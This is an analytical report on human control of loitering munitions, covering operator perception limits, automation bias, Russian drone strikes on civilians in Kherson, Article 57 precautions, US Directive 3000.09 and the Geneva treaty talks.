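The best evidence that operators notice changes is the US Army official's count of more than a dozen wave-offs in Afghanistan, which nobody has independently checked. There is even less evidence that operators refuse to attack. The main public case is still the unproven story of the Orbiter 1K operators in Azerbaijan. Bode and Watts accept that people in war often show no mercy, but they argue that a person always might, while an autonomous weapon attacks whenever the sensor data match its target profile.

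### What the operator can see

The Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb from US Army research in the 1950s, give a rough idea of how close a camera must be to identify a person. An object must span about 13 pixels for half of observers to identify it in detail. If a person is taken to be 0.75 m across, each pixel must cover no more than 6 cm. A camera with a 640-pixel-wide image and a 60-degree field of view achieves this at about 32 m. A drone flying at 25 m/s would then be 1.3 seconds from impact. An abort takes about two seconds on the assumptions used earlier for the Switchblade 300, so the operator would be able to identify the person only when it was too late to turn away.

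With a zoom lens that narrows the field of view to 6 degrees, the same camera could identify a person from about 350 m, or 14 seconds before impact. The picture would be only 37 m wide at that distance. Someone walking toward the target from 30 m to one side would be outside the picture, but would be 10 m from the explosion at impact. Operators therefore depend heavily on what they learned before the dive, for example from a scouting drone that has watched the area for an hour. The Johnson criteria also assume a clear, steady picture and enough time to study it, so these distances are optimistic for jammed or shaky video.

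Soldiers who carry a munition in a backpack launch it close to the fighting, and they may be under fire while they judge the picture. Bode and Watts note that advertisements instead show operators in clean, orderly surroundings. Crews of larger munitions sit farther back but have to stay alert for longer. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps. A Harop can fly for nine hours, so its crew would need to take turns.

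One operator may also have to watch several munitions. WB Group claims that a single person can control ten Warmates at once for a coordinated attack. If the operator looked at each video for three seconds in turn, each munition would go unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. At 25 m/s, it would fly 675 m in that time, and a pedestrian could walk 38 m. The operator could watch one dive closely while the other nine munitions circled, but that would give up the simultaneous attack that WB Group advertises.

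### When software suggests the target

Recognition software can do much of the searching for an operator, but it can also change how carefully the operator looks. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than one's own judgment. She writes that high pressure and stress, which are typical of war, make it worse. She cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

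Linda Skitka and colleagues measured automation bias in a 1999 experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated aircraft. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right about which instrument needed attention. When the aid failed to report a problem, they missed it about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

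Other experiments came closer to targeting. Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) had people choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target, with the help of software that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Correct advice made them faster. With the 80% software, mistakes hurt performance more when the software recommended a choice than when it only displayed information. Michelle Yeh and colleagues (1999) asked people to find targets hidden in terrain while a display pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Similarly, a box around a truck could make it harder for a munition operator to notice the family beside it.

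People don't always defer to software. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some participants then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this effect leveled off among those who knew the most. An operator with a week of training may well know just enough about AI to trust it too much.

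None of these experiments tested loitering munition crews, and their percentages probably don't apply to those crews. No lives depended on the students in Skitka's experiment, which may have made them less careful than a soldier would be. But they also weren't tired, frightened or short of time, and they could check the aid against clear instrument readings, whereas a munition's operator often has only one blurred picture. The tendency itself probably does apply to crews, since researchers have found it in different tasks and among professionals, including airline pilots.

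How well approval protects civilians depends heavily on the size of this effect. Suppose software marks 1,000 objects as military vehicles and 100 of those labels are wrong. An operator who catches 95% of the errors would approve five attacks on the wrong object. An operator who accepts wrong suggestions as often as Skitka's students did would approve about 65. Operators could also catch fewer errors than an independent check would, because they look at the same picture as the software. If mud and shadow make a tractor look like a tank to the software, they may also mislead the person, so a second camera angle would help more than a second look at the same image.

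### The argument that control is nominal

Bode and Watts argue that human control over loitering munitions may be "more nominal than meaningful", meaning that a person formally decides without being able to judge properly.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many munitions contain software that could attack without approval | Makers' descriptions | Brochures exaggerate, and crews may never use the function |
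| At launch, the crew often doesn't know where, when or what the munition will strike | Flights of 15 minutes to six hours, ranges of 5 to 50 km | The operator can learn this from the video before approving |
| The person's judgment is therefore squeezed into a short moment of approval, often under combat stress | Soldiers use the smaller munitions near the front | Some crews have hours, or a scouting drone that has watched the target |
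| Under stress, the operator may trust the software too much or misunderstand the situation | Experiments in other fields, experience with air defense | No published study has measured this in loitering munition crews |
| Approval may therefore be a formality | It follows if the earlier steps hold | They hold for some munitions and not for others |

The experience with air defense comes from an earlier study by Bode and Watts of systems that shoot down missiles and aircraft. Watts summarizes it in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry. As operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, some appeared to lose track of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets. The comparison suits a munition whose software proposes targets every few seconds, but it suits a Switchblade 300 less well because the operator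 usually finds the target.

If the count of Afghan wave-offs is right, operators of an early Switchblade called off enough attacks to show that their control was real. But that munition depended on its operator to find the target, so the wave-offs don't show what happens when an operator confirms targets suggested by software.

Another reply is to compare loitering munitions with what armies would otherwise fire. An unguided 155 mm artillery shell can land more than 100 m from its aim point at long range, and it carries roughly 7 to 11 kg of explosive. A Lancet's warhead weighs at most 3 kg, and its operator can watch the target until close to impact. Bode and Watts accept that small munitions can carry smaller warheads, but also note that companies have a commercial interest in advertising precision. They add that the Lancet and the Kargu-2 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, whose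 blast reaches farther than that of an ordinary warhead of the same size. As with the Switchblade in Afghanistan, the comparison applies only when troops would otherwise have fired the shell.

Bode and Watts also compare the area in which a munition might strike with the effects of inaccurate explosive weapons. A circle with a 50 km radius covers about 7,850 km², and at launch the target could be anywhere inside it. The comparison is convincing for a Harpy that selects its own radar target. It is much weaker for a munition whose operator approves one vehicle on live video, because by then the operator knows where the warhead should land, which nobody knows about an individual unguided shell even after firing it.

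The most serious objection to the argument that human control can be nominal is that its evidence comes from open sources. Watts told the parliamentary inquiry that such sources can't verify the operator's part in authorizing a strike. The argument therefore shows that nominal control is possible, and even likely under certain conditions, but not how often it occurs. The objection applies equally to manufacturers' promises that a human stays in the loop. Since neither side can show how crews behave, the design of the task is the best available guide to whether control is nominal. It is most likely to be nominal when software finds the target and the operator has seconds to respond and nothing else to check the suggestion against.

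Bode and Watts want states to preserve and strengthen a person's direct assessment of each target, which they call a firewall for legal and ethical compliance. Bode adds in a later paper that a human at the end of the process can be "ornamental" if nobody designed the process around that person's abilities. She also argues that focusing on the last step distracts from earlier choices, such as how engineers prepared the data.

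### Kherson

Russian drone pilots in Kherson had the live video and the final decision that supporters of human control ask for. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documented at least 45 drone strikes in two riverside areas, Antonivka and the Dniprovskyi district, that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. The report draws on interviews with 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses, and on 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. Human Rights Watch matched witnesses' accounts to such videos in eight cases, and concluded from these and other videos that the operators knew what they were attacking.

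One victim, Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment in September 2024 when a drone took off from a roof. It followed her for nearly 300 m, which would have taken more than 40 seconds even at 25 km/h. One of the two videos that Human Rights Watch verified shows her swerving on the road for at least 13 seconds before the drone drops its explosive. The explosion wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. The pilot had a clear view and enough time, so neither a poor camera view nor haste explains the attack.

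The drones in the report were quadcopters, most of them small commercial models that drop grenades or mines and can return, so they weren't loitering munitions. The difference matters little here, because the question is what a person with live video chose to do. Some Telegram posts suggest what rules the pilots followed. They included maps with "red zones" and warned that Russian forces would attack any vehicle moving there, although civilians still lived in those areas. If pilots followed that rule, they approved each strike but had little left to judge. Software applying the same rule would have produced much the same result, except that a pilot could have refused to strike.

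UN investigators reached similar conclusions with more evidence. In May 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. According to the Kyiv Independent, the commission used more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews. The United Nations' *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025) reports the commission's findings from that October that the attacks extended over more than 300 km along the Dnipro River, that units under a central command used the same methods, and that Russian authorities had also committed the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. The commission also examined Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but couldn't complete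 that inquiry because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia.

The UN's human rights monitors, a separate body, attributed at least 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries among civilians to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. The Kherson region had 62% of the casualties in Ukrainian-controlled territory, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that 89 civilians were killed and 588 injured near the front line in June 2026, the highest monthly figures so far, and attributes most of those casualties to short-range drones. The commission's chairman said in September 2026 that Russian media and forums were still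 publishing material that indicated deliberate drone attacks on civilians, according to Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), in *UN*.

These casualty totals don't separate deliberate attacks from mistakes, equipment failures or harm to bystanders. The videos come from people who chose to publish successful strikes, so they can't show how many pilots recognized a civilian and turned away. Still, human approval failed to protect civilians in dozens of documented attacks, apparently because the person giving it meant to hit them or didn't care.

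The same commanders would choose what targeting software looks for. A program that recognizes only tanks would ignore a cyclist, so it could be safer than a human operator if it worked well. But an army that publishes maps of places where it will attack every vehicle could load a target profile for every vehicle.

### What approval needs around it

A person needs to approve an attack wherever its lawfulness depends on who someone is, what they are doing or who has just arrived, because current software can't reliably make those judgments. Requiring approval also gives that person a chance to refuse. But it can't make up for a bad picture, only a few seconds of viewing time or an order to attack civilians.

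Training is the usual remedy, and Human Rights Watch asks Russia to teach all drone operators the laws of war and the penalties for breaking them. Existing Switchblade courses last only a week or two. Operators also need practice with software that is sometimes wrong, to learn what its errors look like. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training can't prevent automation bias, armies also have to change the task. Their review found that people monitor automation less carefully when other work competes for their attention, which is a good reason to limit each operator to one dive at a time, assign a second person to watch for civilians, and set a minimum viewing time before the approval button works. Armies will resist this delay for fast-moving targets because some would escape.

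Rules on where and against whom a munition may be used take some of the burden off the operator. Bode and Watts recommend limits on the area and duration of flights, a ban on autonomous use in populated areas and a ban on target profiles for people. Their proposals for autonomous use would remove many of the hardest judgments before launch. If the target is a radar in an empty field, the operator can make several mistakes without killing a civilian. But a rule about location protects civilians only if it restricts attacks, and the red zones in Kherson instead made everyone who moved a target.

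Recorded video lets someone else check the approval afterward. Human Rights Watch recommends that armed forces keep comprehensive flight logs and give oversight bodies and investigators access to them. The logs should include the software's suggestions, how long the operator looked at each one and whether the operator rejected any. If tests show that the software is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 suggestions in a row are all correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An operator who approved all 100 therefore almost certainly approved a mistake. A commander could also insert known errors during training and count how many the operator catches. With these checks, an army could measure whether an operator's control is only nominal.

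A munition that attacks without a link rarely leaves a recording. Even when video exists, someone outside the unit has to act on it. Russian channels themselves posted the footage of the attack on Pavlenko, but Human Rights Watch knew of no credible Russian effort to investigate such attacks, and by September 2026 Russia had left 41 of the UN commission's appeals unanswered.

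## What do law and military policy require of those who approve and abort attacks?

The Russian pilots around Kherson broke the most basic rule of the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. An operator who intends to hit a tank has more detailed duties, most of them set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### What Article 57 requires

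Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as feasible. If they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, they may not launch the attack. Once an attack is under way, the attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

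If a civilian walks up to a rocket launcher that is under attack, the operator must abort only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the launcher's military value. Nobody can make that comparison well in the second or so that a diving Switchblade leaves. Commanders can make it in advance and give the operator a simpler, stricter order, such as to abort whenever a civilian appears. If the operator can't tell whether a figure on the screen is a civilian, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires the operator to treat that person as one.

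When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and that the duty to cancel applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that reading, an operator whose link has broken doesn't violate the duty by failing to abort. Neither does the crew of a second drone that sees a family near the target but can't control the munition. But if the crew radios the operator while the operator's link still works, the danger is apparent to someone who can abort the attack.

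The best-known legal assessment of a late abort comes from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, a NATO crew guided a bomb toward a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and a passenger train drove onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the crew member watching the video saw the train less than a second before impact. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, which it released after learning of the train. Likewise, an operator who aborts a loitering munition's dive and attacks again is making a new decision and has to verify the target again.

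Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty, but the United States, Israel, Turkey and Azerbaijan are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in a 2005 study that the duties to take precautions and to cancel attacks bind every country as customary law. The United States disputes parts of that study, but both it and Israel accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

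### When does the attack begin?

The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An attack with a shell plainly begins when the shell is fired, but an attack with a loitering munition could begin at launch, at lock-on or when the munition dives. Which of these moments counts as the start affects which duties apply when.

If the attack began at launch, a Harop circling for six hours would be attacking before its operator had found anything to hit, and the operator would have had to verify a target that nobody had yet identified. If the attack began with the dive, a Harpy crew would have made its last decision before the attack started, and nobody could verify or cancel anything once it was under way.

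A more workable reading ties the main duties to the last human decision that commits the munition to using force. For a Switchblade, that is the decision to arm it after marking a target. For a munition with terminal guidance, it is the decision to lock on, if the pilot expects to lose the link. For a Harpy, it is the decision to launch. This reading is inferred from the structure of Article 57, and lawyers could dispute it. But it fits the wording, because the duties before an attack apply to those who "plan or decide upon" it, regardless of when the violence begins. The treaty also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which covers the hours the munition spends circling.

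Land mines raise the same difficulty, because the person who lays a mine may be gone long before it explodes. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty reports that experts generally thought an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. By analogy, a Harpy's attack might begin only when a radar crew or a passerby came within its reach. The launch crew would still have to consider those people beforehand.

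Whether the attack happens at launch or at lock-on matters most for the proportionality test. If it happens at launch, the crew has to weigh the harm around every place in the search area where a target might appear, for as long as the munition can fly, rather than the harm around one vehicle, as it would at lock-on.

### Choosing a weapon that nobody can recall

Article 57 doesn't forbid weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Armies routinely use such weapons, including artillery shells and heat-seeking missiles, and governments would not support an interpretation that banned them. A commander may therefore choose a mode that removes the power to cancel, but the duty of precaution also applies to the choice of weapon.

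Suppose that in a village there is a 5% chance that a civilian enters the danger area between lock-on and impact, and that an operator with a working link would notice and abort in time in half of those cases. Keeping the link would then prevent 25 strikes that endanger civilians in every 1,000 attacks. In an empty field, where the chance is 0.1%, it would prevent one in every 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show why the legal answer depends on the circumstances. In the village, a commander who has fiber-optic drones within range would need a good reason to send a munition that will lose its link. In the field, saving the cable for another mission would be easy to justify.

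The commander must also account for the operator's inability to abort when estimating civilian harm. If the unit knows that jammers usually cut the link at 300 m, the commander can't just assume that the operator will turn the munition away if anyone appears. Switching off a working abort function for convenience would be the hardest decision to defend, because keeping it would have had almost no drawback.

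### Directive 3000.09 as it stands

The most detailed public national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, so the deadline was September 3. In mid-August, the department, now called the Department of War, still listed the January 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*, its list of directives. It doesn't seem to have published a newer version since then, though it may have written one.

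The 2023 version of the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The phrase therefore doesn't require a person to approve each target or the weapon to have an abort function. Judgment that a crew exercises hours before impact may be enough.

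Under the Department of Defense's directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or one model of tank. By this definition, Russia's KUB would be autonomous if it does search for anything that looks like an Abrams, and so would a Harpy sent to find any radar of a certain type.

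A target group can also break up after a commander approves an attack on it. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm searches the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group the commander approved.

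The definition also includes "fire and forget" munitions that lock on after launch, provided that their users' tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view. A unit could therefore send a tank-recognizing munition toward a column that a scout had just found, and call the weapon semi-autonomous because nothing else should be there. The directive does not limit how old the scout's report can be.

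The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A munition that has lost its link can't obtain input, so it would have to end the attack by itself. Software could, for example, break off the dive when a locked truck crosses a boundary on the map, or when a set number of seconds has passed since lock-on. Manufacturers' public descriptions of terminal guidance in Ukraine don't mention such a limit.

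The 2023 version dropped the 2012 clause that barred weapons from attacking targets an operator had not already selected if the link was lost. Jamming and degraded communications now appear only in the definition of "failure", and designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. The definitions still partly restrict such attacks, because a munition designed to pick a replacement target when its link breaks would be an autonomous weapon and need a special review.

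| Provision | Switchblade | Harpy | Jammed lock-on munition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | Operator judges the object on live video | Crew judges the area, signals and duration before launch | Operator's last judgment is at lock-on |
| Category | Semi-autonomous if the operator selects each target | Autonomous when it searches a wide area | Semi-autonomous while it follows the marked object |
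| Limits on time and area | Stops or asks the operator | Has to stop by itself | Has to stop by itself |
| Lost communications | May finish an approved attack | No link to lose, in versions without one | May finish the attack, but not pick a new target |
| Senior review | Not for semi-autonomous use alone | Required | Not unless designers intend it to choose targets |

The Harpy column is hypothetical because the US military isn't known to use the weapon. The first column applies to a Switchblade whose data link works until after approval. Just Security writes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target even after losing data connectivity, so a jammed one would belong in the last column.

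An autonomous weapon must pass senior review before formal development and again before it enters service. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it each time, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research in the second review. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also need approval, so a Mini Harpy would require it even if its crews planned to use only the camera. Autonomous weapons that use lethal force are exempt only when they defend bases, ships or vehicles under operator supervision, so a munition sent to search for radars isn't exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit these waivers, and notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

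Two other gaps affect loitering munitions more directly. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review if they have no mode "intended" for autonomous operation. Software that could attack without approval may therefore escape review if the army doesn't intend to use it that way. Just Security illustrates the general pattern with Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so a hand-flown FPV drone on fiber-optic cable probably falls outside it.

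CSIS sees a larger problem in software that selects targets for other weapons, and argues that it should count as part of a weapon system. Under the current text, a program that suggests 50 vehicles an hour as targets to a group of Switchblade operators may not need the review that a single Harpy would, because the operators formally select the targets.

### Britain, Israel, Russia and Ukraine

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase is about as flexible as the American one. A British commander could argue that choosing a small search area at sea was enough involvement for an anti-radar munition, and the policy wouldn't clearly rule that out. Britain has published less than the United States about who must approve such a weapon.

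Israel makes the Harpy, Harop and SkyStriker but doesn't seem to have published a directive comparable to 3000.09. Its diplomats have argued in Geneva that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life, including when they design, test and deploy it. That position would let an army defend a Harpy launch as a human decision, but it gives little guidance on when an operator must be able to abort.

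In papers for the Geneva talks, Russia has accepted that people should control autonomous weapons but insisted that each country decide how. Its list of possible methods includes limits on targets, time and area, and timely human intervention and deactivation. These would cover most of the safeguards that critics want, but the V2U drones that Ukraine recovered without modems couldn't have received an order to deactivate, and the red zones in Kherson used a limit on area to permit more attacks.

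Ukraine seems to have no detailed public policy on autonomous weapons, though it is bound by Additional Protocol I and its officials and manufacturers often speak of keeping a person involved in the final decision. Its commanders presumably have written orders on terminal guidance, but these are understandably secret during a war, so outsiders can't compare what Ukrainian and Russian crews must do when the link is about to fail.

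### From rules to orders

Armies turn these general duties into orders partly by requiring more senior approval as the expected harm grows. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American strikes expected to kill about 30 or more civilians reportedly needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. A Switchblade 300 has such a small warhead that a strike with one will almost never reach such a threshold, so the decision can stay with a junior officer or the operator. This is sensible for one munition, but a unit that launches hundreds could cause as much total harm as a strike that needs high-level approval, without any senior review.

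Rules of engagement, the orders that define when soldiers may use force, usually remain secret. They could turn the problem of link loss into a number that a pilot can remember. For a stationary target, the farthest safe lock-on distance is roughly

lock-on distance = munition speed × (clear radius − danger radius) ÷ walking speed

The clear radius is the distance around the target within which the pilot can see that there are no civilians. If the warhead endangers people within 20 m, the clear radius is 50 m and the drone flies at 25 m/s, a drone locked on within about 540 m of the target will arrive before someone walking at 1.4 m/s from outside the clear radius can reach the danger area. With a clear radius of 30 m, the lock-on distance falls to about 180 m. A rule based on this distance doesn't account for cars, runners or people inside buildings, so an army would need to add a margin,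 but it would still be easier to follow than an order to take "feasible precautions".

For a Harpy, the equivalent order would set a small, empty search area and a launch time just before a raid. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and to understand how jamming affects the weapon's autonomy. Hoffman found no course for soldiers who approve strikes from a drone's video, which suggests that certification on one weapon may leave out part of the job.

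Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires countries to determine, when they develop or buy a new weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out legal reviews under its own policy. A review of a loitering munition has to cover each mode, because a Mini Harpy raises different legal questions when an operator is using its camera than when it is in its autonomous mode. The review should also cover software updates that change how the munition picks or follows targets. Few countries publish their reviews, so it is unclear how many cover each mode or these updates.

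Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. In February, the office that helps teach the principles had staff in only three of its ten authorized posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that isn't a binding instruction. But Directive 3000.09 itself requires monitoring, which would reveal whether a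 munition's locks jump to the wrong vehicle in combat.

### A locked truck drives into a village

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to an ammunition truck 1,000 m away. The drone flies at 25 m/s, and the truck is driving away at 10 m/s toward a village 500 m ahead. A jammer on the truck cuts the pilot's link to the drone when the drone is 300 m behind. The drone hits the truck in the village and kills four people standing nearby.

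The drone closes the gap at 15 m/s, so it loses its link about 47 seconds after lock-on. The truck is then still 30 m short of the village. The drone hits 20 seconds later, when the truck is about 170 m inside.

The pilot couldn't abort during those 20 seconds and isn't responsible for failing to. But for the first 47 seconds, the pilot could see where the truck was heading and could still abort. If the pilot knew the link would fail at 300 m, the danger was apparent before then. Whether the pilot had to abort depends on how many people were likely to be in the village and how important the ammunition was. A pilot who made an honest mistake about this may have broken the rule on precautions without committing a war crime. The treaty that governs the International Criminal Court makes launching an excessive attack a crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

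If the commander ordered pilots to lock on at maximum range regardless of what lay ahead, the commander is responsible for choosing a method that made the deaths likely. Lawyers sometimes discuss this under "command responsibility", a doctrine that makes commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished. A drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the commander's liability would rest on the commander's own decision, or on failing to stop pilots who launched attacks they knew to be unlawful.

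A state is responsible for the conduct of everyone in its armed forces, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it liable to pay compensation for violations. In theory, this is the most dependable form of responsibility because no one has to identify a guilty individual. In practice, victims rarely have a court where they can bring a claim, and the state can deny that the attack broke any rule.

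The designer's role was to decide what the drone does after it loses the link. If the drone had been programmed to stop pursuing a target that crossed a set boundary, it would have broken off at the edge of the village. Leaving out such a limit isn't a crime, and a manufacturer that met the army's specifications is often safe from lawsuits too. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), American courts protect military contractors if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government didn't.

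Small changes to the facts move the responsibility.

| What happened | Who probably answers |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot saw a crowded village ahead, knew the link would fail and let the attack continue | The pilot |
| Jammers cut the link at once, and the pilot had orders to lock on at 1,000 m near villages | The commander, and the pilot too if the order was plainly unlawful |
| The map showed empty land, and the truck turned into an undocumented refugee camp | Possibly nobody, if the crew had taken feasible precautions |
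| The lock jumped to a bus, a fault that army tests had revealed | The state and the officials who fielded the drone |
| The lock jumped to a bus, and the company had hidden its test results | The company, and any managers who hid them |

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which people are wrongfully killed and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias described the general problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, arguing that if a weapon truly makes its own choices, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to punish the machine.

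The argument is weak for a munition that follows a marked truck. A person chose the truck, the method and the moment, and the software made no choice that could replace those decisions. No one is to blame for the strike in the third row of the table because it was an accident, as it would have been if an artillery shell had hit the camp. The argument is stronger for weapons that match a stored profile. The Molniya crew in Zaporizhzhia picked a gas station, but engineers taught the software which objects to attack, and a commander may have understood neither the training data nor its errors. Each of these people may have been a little careless without having the knowledge that a criminal court requires.

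That result also occurs without autonomy. In October 2015, an American gunship crew attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The US military attributed the attack to human errors and equipment failures and disciplined 16 people, but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them knew the building was a hospital. Autonomy would probably make such cases more common by dividing decisions among more people. It would also leave less evidence, so outsiders might not be able to tell which row of the table applied.

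### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In drafts from 2024 and 2025, the chair of the treaty's expert group proposed requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, duration and area. In September 2026, the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group didn't settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

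The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, took up the question in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the decision as a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude one by the end of 2026.

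Counts of the countries that support a treaty vary. The tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, is close to the "around 100" that Khaama Press took from Reuters. The ICRC cited a larger number, the 163 countries that backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on "an instrument". Countries that would accept only a political commitment could also support that wording.

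The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on duration and area, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Its main legal argument is that the duties in Article 57 belong to people, who can't fulfill them if they don't know what the weapon will hit. Bode and Watts add that the technology is spreading faster than the talks are progressing. They counted nearly 24 countries producing loitering munitions by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017.

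The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules. Governments on this side generally argue that existing law already applies to every weapon and that a treaty could prohibit useful technology before anyone understands it. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for example by deactivating munitions that miss their targets. A munition that breaks off its attack at the edge of a village would be another example, and a badly drafted ban might discourage it.

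A Harpy crew already has to obey Article 57, but existing law doesn't specify how long a munition may search after its crew's last decision, or whether the crew must be able to call it back. Each army now decides this for itself. A treaty could set common limits. Under the ICRC's proposals, a Harpy without a datalink would probably fail the requirement for timely intervention, even though it attacks radars rather than people.

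Such a treaty would do much less about jamming. Most proposals define an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, so a munition that loses its link while following a truck its pilot marked would usually fall outside the definition. The piloted drones around Kherson would also fall outside it, and their crews were already violating a treaty that Russia had ratified.

Because the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate elsewhere, as the countries that banned antipersonnel mines did in 1997 without the United States or Russia. That ban led most of the world to give up the weapon. But five members that border Russia withdrew after it invaded Ukraine, and Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation.
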